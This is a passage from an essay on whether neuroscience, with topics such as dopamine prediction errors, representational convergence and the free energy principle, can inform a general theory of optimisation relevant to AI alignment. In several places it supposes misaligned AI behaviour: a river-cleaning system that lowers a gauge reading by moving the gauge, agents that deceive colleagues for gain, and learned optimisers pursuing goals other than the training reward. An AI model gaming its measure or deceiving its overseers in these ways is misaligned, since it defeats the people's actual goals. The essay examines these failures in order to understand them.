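Pillow also doubts that the levels separate cleanly in a brain. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) examines how the practical limits of biology restrict the algorithms a brain can use. Marr accepted some of this, noting that brains have far more connections per cell than computers have per logic gate, because nerve fibres can grow in three dimensions, and that this favours algorithms that do many things at once.

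Pillow's examples show that recordings can reveal things about brains that theorists had missed, but not that those things are general. For example, finding grid cells in a rat does not establish whether every system that navigates well needs them. The success of trained networks also does little to support the case for neuroscience in this dispute, because engineers achieved it without fully understanding either the task or the brain.

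### Birds and aeroplanes

Tom Griffiths, a psychologist who builds mathematical models of thought, also compares the study of minds to the study of flight, but he draws the opposite lesson. People often tell him that nobody would design a jet by starting with birds. In *Aerodynamics For Cognition*, Griffiths (2017) replies that birds and jets both have to stay in the air, so someone can learn aerodynamics by studying wings and then apply it to jets. He studies people to find the corresponding principles of intelligence.

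One of his examples begins with an apparent defect. People overestimate the frequency of plane crashes and shark attacks, because such events come to mind easily. Griffiths and his student Falk Lieder asked what an agent should do if it has time to imagine only a few of the possible results of a decision. If outcome $x$ has probability $p(x)$ and value $u(x)$, a good strategy is to imagine outcomes at a rate

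$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,|u(x)|$$

and then give the over-imagined ones less weight. Suppose a gamble wins £10 almost every time but loses £10,000 once in a thousand. Someone who imagines ten outcomes in proportion to their probability has only a 1% chance of thinking of the loss at all, and will probably conclude that the gamble is excellent. In fact it slightly loses money on average. Under the better strategy about half the imagined outcomes are losses, because $0.001 \times 10{,}000 = 10$ and $0.999 \times 10 = 9.99$.

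This is a good example of how studying one species can point towards a general principle. Psychologists noticed the habit in people, but the mathematics applies to any agent that has to estimate an average from a few samples. Survey data alone could not have established that generality without the mathematics. Griffiths seems to agree. According to American Scientist's *Frameworks of the Mind* (2026), a review of his book *The Laws of Thought*, he wrote that the key was to look for principles that might apply to "any mind, anywhere in the universe". His aim is close to Kosoy's, though he comes to it from psychology.

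People who use the comparison with flight also disagree about what the Wright brothers learned from birds. In a May 1900 letter to the engineer Octave Chanute, reproduced in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, Wilbur Wright wrote that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. The brothers built gliders whose wings twisted in the same way. But *The Critical Twist* (Callander, 1989) reports that Orville later could not think of anything original they had learned from watching birds. He compared learning from birds to learning magic from a magician, because the audience notices the trick only after learning what to look for. The brothers had also read descriptions of how birds use their wings, and Wilbur was fiddling with a cardboard box in their bicycle shop when he found a practical way to twist a wing.

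Orville's remark supports Marr. If researchers can recognise a general principle in a brain only when they already have it in mind, they will use brain data to confirm theories more often than to find them. Still, Wilbur needed only one movement from birds that he could try out on a kite, not a complete theory of them. The brothers later built a wind tunnel to measure lift. In a letter in the Shapell manuscript collection, Orville recalls both the tunnel and the hawks and eagles that soared over Kitty Hawk every day.

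The comparison between birds and aeroplanes works because both fly through the same air. Minds also share constraints when they face the same problem, such as learning from little data or deciding with little time. It is much harder to identify a shared constraint that would shape their goals. Two agents could face identical problems of learning and planning, yet one could use what it learned to protect a forest that the other wanted to cut down.

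### People as counterexamples

Kosoy intends her theory to cover people, partly because she wants to use it to design AI systems that learn values from them. Facts about people can therefore refute the theory, but they cannot prove it, because people are only one of the cases it covers.

Suppose a theorist proves that any agent capable of long-term planning will deceive its colleagues whenever it expects to benefit. Most people pass up many chances to do this, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must not hold for them. Knowing which one would be useful, because an engineer might be able to build an AI for which it doesn't hold either.

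Kosoy already uses facts about people in this way. Some methods for inferring a person's goals assume that the person acts perfectly and knows everything relevant. She calls this assumption "wildly unrealistic" and instead models people as agents who are still learning and may learn imperfectly.

A counterexample does less to refute a claim about most agents than a claim about all agents. Kosoy says that most possible minds would not share human values. The eight billion people who do share them don't refute this, because they all have the same kind of brain.

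### The diamond and the protein computers

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope (2022), two alignment researchers, thought that the search for generality had led theorists to start in the wrong place. They criticised the well-known exercise of writing a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, assuming unlimited computing power. Diamond is an appealing goal because it seems easy to define, as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. But if the program discovers that atoms are made of something else and rebuilds its model of physics, its goal may no longer refer to anything in the new model.

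Theorists had asked how a variant of AIXI could be made to want diamonds. Turner and Pope objected that no evidence singled out AIXI as the place to look for an answer. Some people, however, do value diamonds, and each of them came to do so through a real sequence of events in a brain, so there must be an explanation even if researchers don't know it. Turner and Pope also expected the first human-level AI systems to acquire values in a way much more like human learning than like AIXI, an idea they went on to develop as shard theory.

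Turner and Pope illustrated the point with a thought experiment in which computers made of protein stand for humans. An alien visits and mentions that its species solved alignment some time ago. The aliens built the computers and trained them, perhaps with reinforcement learning, using crude built-in rewards such as a circuit that responds to certain carbohydrates. Some of the computers ended up with values like yours. The alien has forgotten the details and can't promise that the method works at higher levels of intelligence, but it leaves a few billion of the computers behind. Turner and Pope think many alignment researchers should then make finding out how the aliens did it their top priority.

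The story is persuasive but slightly unfair, because the aliens were trying to produce those values, whereas evolution has no aims. Turner and Pope acknowledged this difference but thought it did not affect their main point, that such minds exist and have an explanation.

One critic argued that formal problems like the diamond exercise are well motivated, because someone who reasons carefully about how to give an AI a goal will run into them. Turner and Pope partly conceded this, adding a note that there might be good reasons to study the problem and that they were criticising the unexplained jump from diamonds to AIXI. Another critic thought a technique that worked for AIXI might well be adapted to other designs.

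A third objection was that nobody values diamonds in the sense the exercise requires. People want them as scarce symbols, partly because of clever marketing, and few care about carbon bonds. This seems correct, so people have not solved the original problem. But they may have solved the part that matters most. A woman who treasures her grandmother's ring would be upset to learn that a thief had replaced the stone with an imitation that looks the same to her. She cares about an object in the world and not only about what she sees, and the engineer in the river example wants her system to do the same.

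Turner and Pope's argument doesn't show, and doesn't need to show, that any feature of the brain is general. They reject the first premise, at least as a place to start, because an engineer who wants one AI with good goals needs only one method that works. But the method may not work on a system much more capable than a person. The alien gave no guarantee that it would, and Kosoy would say that a working example without a theory is not enough in that case.

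### How to tell what is general

A theorem can show that a feature of the brain is general, just as Marr's rules for the cash register imply addition for every possible shop. For example, people, mice and various computer models all have units that respond to edges at particular angles. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers et al., 2026) cites work showing that such units are the best way to break down natural images when energy is limited. This conclusion covers any system that meets those conditions, but a system that has plentiful energy or never processes natural images might do something else.

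Independent appearance is weaker evidence, but it doesn't require a proof. Wilbur Wright used it in a 1909 deposition, also reproduced by Smithsonian Education, to explain why he had believed that people could fly. Insects, fish, reptiles, birds and mammals all flew with very different bodies, so flight evidently did not depend on any one of those bodies.

It is hard to know whether two cases are independent. The review of Griffiths's book describes Roger Shepard's 1987 law that the less similar two things seem to an animal, the less likely it is to apply what it learned about one to the other. People, rats and pigeons all follow this law, but they inherited their brains from a common ancestor and may follow it only because of that shared ancestry. Artificial networks are a better test because they have no such ancestor.

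### Do networks and brains converge?

When a network processes a photograph, each of its units becomes active to some degree. Researchers treat this pattern of activity as a point in space, and the arrangement of the points for many photographs as the network's representation of them. Two systems have similar representations if they place the same photographs close together. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become larger and more capable, because they are all approaching the same accurate picture of reality.

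The best evidence that brains share in this comes from Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They broke the activity of dozens of vision networks into more than 200,000 separate dimensions. For each dimension $d$ they measured how accurately each of $m$ other networks could predict it, and took the median:

$$\text{universality}_d = \text{median}(r_{d,1}, r_{d,2}, \ldots, r_{d,m})$$

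They then measured how well brain scans of eight people looking at the same 872 photographs could predict each dimension. Most dimensions were specific to one network and had no counterpart in the brain. But the more widely the networks shared a dimension, the better it tended to match the brain, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.68. This was true even of networks with different designs or training tasks. Fewer than ten of the most widely shared dimensions were enough to preserve nearly all of a network's similarity to the brain.

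Some of the effect arises because universal dimensions also tend to account for most of a network's activity. When Chen and Bonner controlled for this, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40. Untrained networks also shared some dimensions, but these matched the brain much less well, so learning must contribute to the effect.

If capable systems converge on one way of representing the world, better networks should resemble brains more closely. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compares networks' accuracy at recognising objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with how well they predict the activity of neurons in monkeys. The two rose together until accuracy reached about 70%, when the best networks explained roughly half the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, more accurate networks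 made worse predictions. One network that beat people at the task in 2023 predicted the monkeys' neural activity no better than a small network from 2019.

The researchers also asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise an object. The most accurate networks increasingly relied on other features, including backgrounds and watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the same parts as people, the match with monkey neurons improved. So networks can become more brainlike, but the most capable ones did not do so without this extra training.

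These findings are compatible with Chen and Bonner's, because a network could keep a small core that it shares with the brain while the rest drifts away. Cheung (2026), in *Beneficial Misalignment*, would expect some drift. He thinks of human intelligence as a point, or a small region, in a large space of possible abilities. A system that starts out less capable than people will become more like them as it approaches that region, but there is no reason for it to stay similar once it has passed through.

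A further problem is that similarity is hard to measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score as more alike even when they have nothing in common. Take two unrelated representations of $n$ items, with $d_x$ and $d_y$ uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance. On average their squared covariances add up to

$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

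and not to zero, so wider networks look more similar by chance. Deeper networks have a similar advantage, since researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer networks offer 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items to measure how high the scores would be if the representations were unrelated. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure between vision and language networks disappeared. The representations still matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that still showed convergence differ from the others in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between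 local and overall structure may not fully explain the result.

*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 14 networks trained on recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. The researchers recorded six people watching three hours of the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, then compared the networks' representations of the recordings with vision and language networks' representations of the same scenes. To check for chance agreement, they slid one sequence along the other instead of shuffling it, because neighbouring moments in a programme resemble each other anyway. The networks that best captured standard features of brain activity were more similar to language networks in overall structure, but not consistently more similar to vision networks. Agreement about which moments were most alike showed no consistent trend with either kind of network.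 This is nearly the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found, and with six viewers and one programme it is too early to say why.

So there is some convergence, but its extent depends on the measure, and its cause is disputed. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* attributes it to shared circumstances. Bees can see ultraviolet but not red, and Bosch and colleagues doubt that a larger brain and more experience would make a bee see a meadow as a human does. They expect two systems to agree where their senses, tasks and surroundings overlap, and to differ elsewhere for good reasons. On this account, vision networks resemble people partly because they learn from photographs of things people care about, taken and labelled by people. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) replies that this makes convergence seem too easy to achieve, because evolution and a training program work so differently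 that a shared outcome suggests a shared constraint, even if the data are similar.

Mathematics could help settle this, and in very simple cases it already has. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites a proof that deep linear networks, in which each layer only forms weighted sums of its inputs, learn similar representations when trained by the usual method. Nobody has a comparable proof that covers both a modern network and a brain.

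The larger gap for a theory of optimisation is that these studies compare only how systems represent the world, not what they are trying to do. Two systems can have very similar representations but different goals, as a lifeguard and a shark may when they see a swimmer. More relevant evidence would be a method of learning from success and failure that researchers had worked out mathematically, used in machines and also found in brains. The best-known candidate is learning from reward prediction errors, which some neurons appear to signal with dopamine.

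## Dopamine and prediction error in brains and algorithms

Certain neurons deep in the brain release more dopamine, a chemical that influences other neurons, when a reward is better than expected. Many machine-learning programs also learn from the difference between actual and expected reward, called the reward prediction error. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) describes a close link between advances in reinforcement learning theory and experiments on the brain. Because of this link, dopamine is a good test of whether studying one kind of optimiser can contribute to a general theory of optimisation.

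### From salivating dogs to an algorithm

Ivan Pavlov trained dogs to expect food some time after a buzzer sounded, and they began to salivate at the buzzer. But an effect called blocking shows that animals don't always learn to connect two things that happen together. A rat first learns that food follows a light. The experimenter then plays a sound along with the light, and food still follows. Afterwards the rat expects food when it sees the light but not when it hears the sound alone, even though food followed the sound every time during training.

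In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that explains this. Let $V$ be the reward an animal expects from all the cues present, $r$ the reward it gets, and $\alpha$ a learning rate between 0 and 1. Each trial changes the expectation by

$$\Delta V = \alpha\,(r - V)$$

With a reward of 1 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the rat's expectation rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. When the experimenter introduces the sound, the light already predicts nearly all the food, so the error is close to zero and the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. As Starkweather and Uchida explain, a cue gains strength under this rule only when events violate a prediction.

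The rule treats a trial as a single event, so it cannot represent when the food is due. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto solved this problem in the 1980s with an algorithm called temporal-difference learning. They drew on data about how animals learn, as Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) recount in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*. The algorithm tries to predict all the reward still to come:

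$$V(t) = E\left[r(t) + \gamma\, r(t+1) + \gamma^2 r(t+2) + \dots\right]$$

Here $E$ means the average expected value, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Checking this prediction directly would mean waiting for every future reward to arrive. But if the predictions are right, the value now should equal the reward now plus the discounted value a moment later. Any difference is an error that the learner can use immediately:

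$$\delta(t) = r(t) + \gamma V(t+1) - V(t)$$

Similarly, a commuter who meets a traffic jam revises her estimated arrival time without waiting to find out how late she gets home.

### A light, a pause and some juice

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, a short pause follows, and then a monkey gets juice worth 1. To keep the sums simple, let $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The learner stores one value for the light and another for the pause, and both start at 0. (Researchers call a situation that has its own value a *state*.)

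On the first trial the juice is a complete surprise. The error is $1 - 0 = 1$, so the value of the pause rises to 0.5. On the second trial the start of the pause is itself good news, because it takes the learner from a state worth 0 to one worth 0.5. That error raises the value of the light to 0.25. When the juice comes, it exceeds expectations by only 0.5. The errors continue like this:

| Trial | Light comes on | Pause begins | Juice is due |
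|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, but no juice comes | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The prediction error first occurs when the juice arrives. With learning, it moves back through the pause to the light and stays there, because nothing earlier predicts the light. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is negative at exactly the moment the juice was due.

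### The match with dopamine neurons

According to *Discovering Dopamine's Role in Reward Prediction Error* (Gadye, 2021), Wolfram Schultz set out to learn how dopamine neurons contribute to movement, hoping to understand Parkinson's disease. He recorded from these neurons in awake monkeys as they reached into a small box for a treat, and the activity did not fit what he expected of cells that control movement.

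In later experiments, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst when a monkey touched a piece of apple or received a drop of juice, but not after a puff of air on the hand. When a light regularly came before the juice, the burst moved over several days from the juice to the light. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired below their usual rate at the moment the juice should have come, more than a second after the light. Juice that arrived half a second early or late produced a burst again.

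According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From Conditioning Monkeys to Drug Addiction* (2013), Peter Dayan, Read Montague and Terrence Sejnowski noticed the resemblance between dopamine activity and the prediction error in learning algorithms, and published a model of it in 1996 after seven rejections. Montague said they had "tripped and guessed a basically correct setting". The 1997 review with Schultz made the idea famous.

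The match between dopamine signals and Sutton and Barto's algorithm did not arise quite independently. Sutton and Barto took inspiration from animals, so it is less surprising that an animal's brain contains something like their algorithm. The algorithm is general because there is a proof that, under certain conditions, its predictions converge on the true values, whether the learner is a monkey or a program.

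Schultz and colleagues also recognised that the neurons responded in much the same way to different rewards, so their signal did not indicate what the animal had received. An agent that learned from this signal alone might head for food when it was thirsty. They also noted that no one knew how the brain keeps track of the time since the light came on. Their model assumed a separate stored value for each moment, an assumption that later became central to a dispute.

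### An algorithm that showed neuroscientists where to look

Ordinary temporal-difference learning predicts the average reward. If a spout gives either no drops or ten, with equal probability, the prediction settles at five, which is a number of drops that never comes out. In 2017 AI researchers published an alternative, distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole range of possible rewards. One version does this with many predictors that weigh good and bad surprises differently:

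$$V_i \leftarrow V_i + \begin{cases} \alpha_i^{+}\,\delta_i & \text{if } \delta_i > 0 \\ \alpha_i^{-}\,\delta_i & \text{if } \delta_i \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A predictor that learns three times as much from good surprises settles at 7.5 drops. A good surprise is then 2.5 drops above the prediction and a bad one 7.5 below, and the two balance because $3 \times 2.5 = 7.5$. A predictor with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. Together, enough of these optimistic and pessimistic predictors describe the full set of possible rewards. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) report in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* that the method can at least double the performance of some deep-learning systems.

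To find out whether the brain did the same, they reanalysed a Harvard laboratory's recordings from mice. In one task, six mice received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. The dopamine neurons switched from firing below their usual rate to firing above it at different amounts. If they all used the same prediction, they should have switched at about the same amount. When a mouse got 5 microlitres, 13 of the 40 neurons fired clearly above their usual rate and 10 clearly below it. The differences were consistent, since a neuron's switching point in half of the data predicted its switching point in the other half.

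In a second task, five other mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 neurons, 10 treated the 50% odour as significantly better than a neutral neuron would, and 9 treated it as significantly worse. Chance would have produced about three such neurons in total.

Variety alone could have other causes, but the theory also predicts that neurons that respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones will have higher switching points, like the predictor that settled at 7.5. Dabney and colleagues found this pattern, and the alternative models they tested could not explain it. They also reconstructed the approximate distribution of rewards from the neurons' activity. Most of the mice contributed only a few neurons, but the main patterns also appeared within the mouse that contributed the most. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports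 similar results from single neurons in another brain region, the anterior cingulate cortex of primates.

Other researchers had seen the variety before but treated it as noise or as a problem for the theory, and one early study mentioned it only in a footnote. The pattern became noticeable only once someone had a reason to look for it. This new match is better evidence of convergence than the original one, because AI researchers had added the feature to improve their programs, without knowing that mice might have it. The evidence is still not fully independent, because the method modifies an algorithm inspired by animals.

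### Eleven tests of the standard theory

Another possibility is that animals learn about rewards by tracking how often a bell came before food, rather than how often food follows a bell. Suppose food follows all ten rings of a bell but also arrives thirty times without one. Food then follows 100% of the rings, but the bell came before only 10 of the 40 deliveries, or 25%.

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) developed an algorithm that, when a reward arrives, looks back for cues that preceded it more often than chance would explain. On this account, dopamine marks an event whose cause is worth learning. The algorithm reproduces many of the classic results, including blocking, so the researchers designed eleven tests for which its predictions differ from the standard theory's. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens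 of mice, a region where the standard theory had strong support.

In the first test, mice with no experience of experiments received drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. The dopamine response to the drops rose over time in every mouse, although the standard theory predicts that it will start high and fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they had not needed time to discover that they liked sugar. The dopamine response was also larger after a longer wait, whereas the standard theory predicts a larger response when a reward comes early.

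Several other tests used a tone that came three seconds before the sugar:

- When the delay increased permanently to nine seconds, the mice soon learned to lick later. Their dopamine response to the tone did not shrink, and there was no dip at the old three-second mark.
- When the sugar stopped coming, the mice stopped licking for it, but the tone continued to release dopamine long afterwards.
- The response did not travel back from the sugar to the tone through the gap, as it does in the middle column of the table. It simply grew at the tone. In the same year, however, Amo and colleagues reported a gradual shift of the kind that the standard theory predicts.

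In the last test, two cues came in sequence before the sugar reward, and the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. All the mice learned the task, although the standard theory predicted that they would learn nothing.

Jeong and colleagues concluded that dopamine in this region does not signal a temporal-difference error. They admitted one large gap in their argument, which is that the predictions of temporal-difference theory depend on which states the animal distinguishes, and a theorist can choose those states almost freely. They ruled out the conventional choices, but thought this freedom made the theory impossible to refute at present. The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* likewise calls for models that experiments could prove wrong.

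*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) is a direct reply. Mice learned that a cue predicted a reward, and then extra rewards began to arrive between trials. The mice licked less and released less dopamine at the original cue when the extra rewards came without warning, but neither response changed when the extra rewards had their own cue. An account in which animals learn by looking back from rewards to cues cannot easily explain the difference, because the original cue precedes a smaller share of the rewards in both cases. Temporal-difference learning can explain it if the time between trials is represented suitably. Roughly, surprise rewards make waiting more valuable, so if the value of waiting rises from 0 to 0.4 and the cue is worth 1, the prediction error at the cue falls from 1 to 0.6.

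This explanation depends on choosing the right states, which is partly the freedom that Jeong and colleagues complained about. But their own algorithm made a definite prediction here that turned out to be wrong.

Other experiments support part of the standard theory but change its details. In *Dopamine and learning*, Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025) discuss a study that tested whether dopamine drives learning through a prediction error or just makes the reward seem better. The results favoured the prediction error. In June 2026, Mesa reported in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* that Campbell and colleagues had stimulated dopamine fibres in mice with light instead of giving them a natural reward, so the result need not depend on thirst or taste. Mesa describes the result as support for the standard model.

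However, the error may be about more than the amount of reward. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) gave animals the reward first and the cue second. The animals learned to connect the cue with that particular reward, and also learned that the cue signalled the reward's absence. Suppressing dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue prevented both kinds of learning. The researchers concluded that dopamine acts as a general teaching signal and does not just convey value.

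The evidence for some kind of prediction error is therefore strong, and Jeong and colleagues use errors about the rate of events in their own account. Whether the brain runs the algorithm in the table, with its row of states, is much less certain. Programs that use the algorithm will work equally well either way. If the critics are right, though, brains and machines have not converged on the same solution as closely as people thought, and engineers may have another learning method to try.

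### A network that learned how to learn

In the examples so far, an error signal changes expectations about a particular cue. Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, studied what such a signal can produce in a network with memory. They trained networks whose activity carries over from one moment to the next and whose input includes their previous rewards. In one kind of task, each game offered several options whose unknown chances of paying out changed from game to game.

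The researchers then froze the weights, which stopped further training, but the networks still learned. At the start of a new game, they tried the options and then settled on the one that gave the most reward.

For example, suppose one of two levers pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the player doesn't know which is which. A win on the left lever multiplies the odds that it is the better one by $0.9/0.1 = 9$, and a loss divides them by 9. A network can therefore play well without changing its weights, by keeping a running count in its activity. Wang and colleagues suggested that the brain works in a similar way, with dopamine slowly training the connections of the prefrontal cortex and the activity there then carrying out a faster learning procedure.

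Some alignment researchers saw this result as evidence that training tends to produce learned optimisers. In an online discussion, a machine-learning researcher objected that it should not have changed anyone's mind. The best strategy in these games depends on past rewards, and reinforcement learning usually finds good strategies, so anyone who knew the basics would expect the network to use its past rewards. The researcher accepted calling this a learned learning procedure, but argued that if an optimiser is a system that searches internally, the network's behaviour in the game cannot show that it is one. Evan Hubinger agreed that the experiment was not evidence about the network's internal structure, although he and his colleagues had earlier described this line of research as the closest anyone had come to producing learned optimisers.

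Others defended the result. One participant said that OpenAI had trained similar networks to solve mazes, and doubted that a network could find the exits so reliably without some form of search. The same participant argued that if dopamine does train the prefrontal cortex in this way, and people search for plans there, then the only known general intelligence already contains a learned optimiser. Another cited research suggesting that such networks do more than repeat the last choice that won, and come close to ideal statistical reasoning.

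The objection seems right about the lever games. Keeping a count is learning, but it does not involve comparing plans, so it would not meet Hubinger's definition. It might meet Flint's, because the system ends up at the better lever wherever that lever is. The argument about the prefrontal cortex is more interesting, but it depends on a hypothesis about the brain that the network experiments cannot confirm. The main worry about learned optimisers is that they might pursue something other than the training reward, but in these games the fast learning procedure served the same reward as the slow one.

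### What travelled and what did not

Psychologists gave computer scientists a puzzle about rats, and the solution became a standard method in machine learning. This is a clear case of animal research contributing to a general theory, though mathematicians had to do the generalising. The recordings of neurons contributed less to AI, because both algorithms existed before anyone found them in the brain, but they did provide encouragement. In *Asterisk*, Marblestone describes DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system as partly an echo of dopamine-based learning. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, say that finding distributional learning in the brain increased their confidence that AI research was on the right track. That is reasonable, but the programs' scores were already a good reason to use the method.

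Neuroscientists gained more from the exchange than AI researchers did. Temporal-difference learning gave them a quantity, the prediction error, to compare with the activity of dopamine neurons, and distributional learning explained some variation among those neurons that had looked like noise. Critics of the standard theory benefited too, since Jeong and colleagues could design their eleven tests only because its predictions were precise enough to contradict.

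All of this concerns how a system learns from reward. The formula for $\delta$ takes the reward $r$ as given, and the mathematics works for any choice of $r$. A young songbird's dopamine neurons respond when a note comes closer to its tutor's song, whereas those of Schultz's monkeys responded to juice. The engineer could likewise use temporal-difference learning to train her river-cleaning system on the gauge's reading. The better the training worked, the more accurately the system would predict the reading, including how far it would fall if someone moved the gauge upstream.

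## Free energy and proxy failure as general theories

Temporal-difference learning works for any reward, so it can't explain why a system has one goal and not another. Two more ambitious theories try to include goals. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed the free energy principle, which describes perception, action and goals with a single quantity. He and his colleagues apply it to anything that maintains its own existence. The theory of proxy failure concerns systems that pursue a measurable stand-in for their goal, and its proponents find examples in brains, governments, peacocks and AI.

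### Wanting as a kind of predicting

A woman at home starts to shiver. Active inference, the theory of behaviour that Friston and others derive from the free energy principle, treats her wish to be warm as a prediction that she will be warm. Shivering conflicts with that prediction. She can reduce the mismatch by revising her beliefs (perhaps the heating is off) or by acting (turning the heating on).

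Let $o$ be what she observes, $s$ the state of the world behind it, $q(s)$ the probabilities she currently gives to the possible states, and $p$ her model of how states and observations go together. Free energy is then

$$F = E_q\left[\ln q(s) - \ln p(o, s)\right] = D_{KL}\left[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\right] - \ln p(o)$$

where $E_q$ means an average weighted by her current beliefs. The term $D_{KL}$ measures how far those beliefs are from the ones her evidence supports, and it is never negative. The last term is called surprise, and it is large when her model gives the observation a low probability.

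Suppose she starts 90% sure that the heating is on, and her model gives a 10% chance of shivering if it is on and 80% if it is off. The overall probability of shivering is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.17$, so the surprise is $-\ln 0.17 \approx 1.77$. If she shivers but stays 90% sure, the mismatch between her belief and the evidence adds 0.32, making $F$ about 2.09. Lowering her confidence to 53%, as the evidence warrants, brings $F$ down to 1.77. To get it lower, she has to stop shivering. Feeling comfortable has a probability of 0.83, so turning on the heating can reduce $F$ to about 0.19.

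To plan, she has to consider observations she hasn't made yet. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* gives a formula for the expected free energy of a plan $\pi$ at each future moment:

$$G(\pi) = D_{KL}\left[Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,P(o)\right] + E_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\left[H[P(o \mid s)]\right]$$

The first term compares the observations $Q$ the agent predicts under the plan with the observations $P$ it prefers. The second measures ambiguity, or how uncertain the observation would be even if the agent knew the state of the world. An agent that minimises $G$ therefore seeks both what it prefers and situations where its evidence is clear. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* compares such an agent to a "crooked scientist", who looks for evidence to confirm a favourite hypothesis.

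Suppose the engineer's river system is set to prefer a low gauge reading, with a preferred probability of $P = 0.9$, and the predicted probability of a low reading is 0.2 if the system does nothing. The first term is then about 1.36. Cleaning the water might raise the predicted probability to 0.9 and reduce the term to zero, but so might moving the gauge. If both plans leave the readings equally predictable, they have the same expected free energy. She could define the preference over the state of the river instead of the reading, but then she would have to make sure the system's model represented a clean river correctly. She can use active inference to write the goal down, but she still has to get the right goal into the system.

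### Anything that lasts

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, observe that many biological theories ask what things must do in order to exist. They turn the question round and ask what things must do if they exist. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A thing that lasts has characteristic states, and it tends to return to them from wherever it starts.
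2. It also has a boundary, and the inside and the outside affect each other only through this boundary. Part of the boundary senses and part of it acts. In a single-celled organism, the membrane senses, and the filaments beneath it act.
3. For each state of the sensing part, there is a most likely state of the inside. An observer can treat that inner state as if it encoded a belief about the outside.
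4. The inside and the acting part then tend to change as if they were minimising free energy.

The first step closely resembles Flint's definition of an optimising system. Friston and colleagues would add that one can describe Flint's regrowing tree as predicting its surroundings and acting to make the predictions come true. The mathematics applies straightforwardly only to things with more inner states, and more acting states, than sensory ones, but that still includes a great many things. They call the principle "(almost) tautological" and consider this a point in its favour.

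### The trouble with fitting everything

Critics see the same generality as a warning. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) argues that it is hard to say what the principle predicts or rules out, because its users can change their assumptions about the model of the world, the approximations and the neural machinery from one application to the next. If the shivering woman turns on the heating, they can say she expected to be warm, and if she sits in a T-shirt, they can say she expected to be cold, perhaps because she is training for a polar expedition. Jeong and colleagues made a similar complaint about the standard theory of dopamine. According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), generality is still the main criticism of the free energy principle.

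Friston and colleagues agree that no experiment can refute the free energy principle. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball but can be used to calculate the path of a particular ball. Similarly, a specific model of a specific animal based on the free energy principle can turn out to be false.

*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) accepts that the principle can't be tested but disputes the comparison with the principle of least action. Physicists would have regarded least action as a mathematical curiosity if most physical systems had turned out not to follow from it. A closer parallel is Noether's theorem, which matches symmetries with conservation laws, because the free energy principle also matches one mathematical description with another. Friston and colleagues say in a footnote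 that this might be the better analogy.

Another objection is that enthusiasts of the free energy principle mistake the map for the territory, by treating a way of describing a cell as a fact about what the cell does. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) reply that the principle is a theory about how to model things that appear to model their environments, so using it properly does not involve this mistake.

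These replies defend the principle well, but accepting them means accepting most of a sceptic's doubts about whether studying brains can inform alignment. The principle fits a harmful system as well as a helpful one, so all the useful predictions come from the specific models, and each model needs its own evidence.

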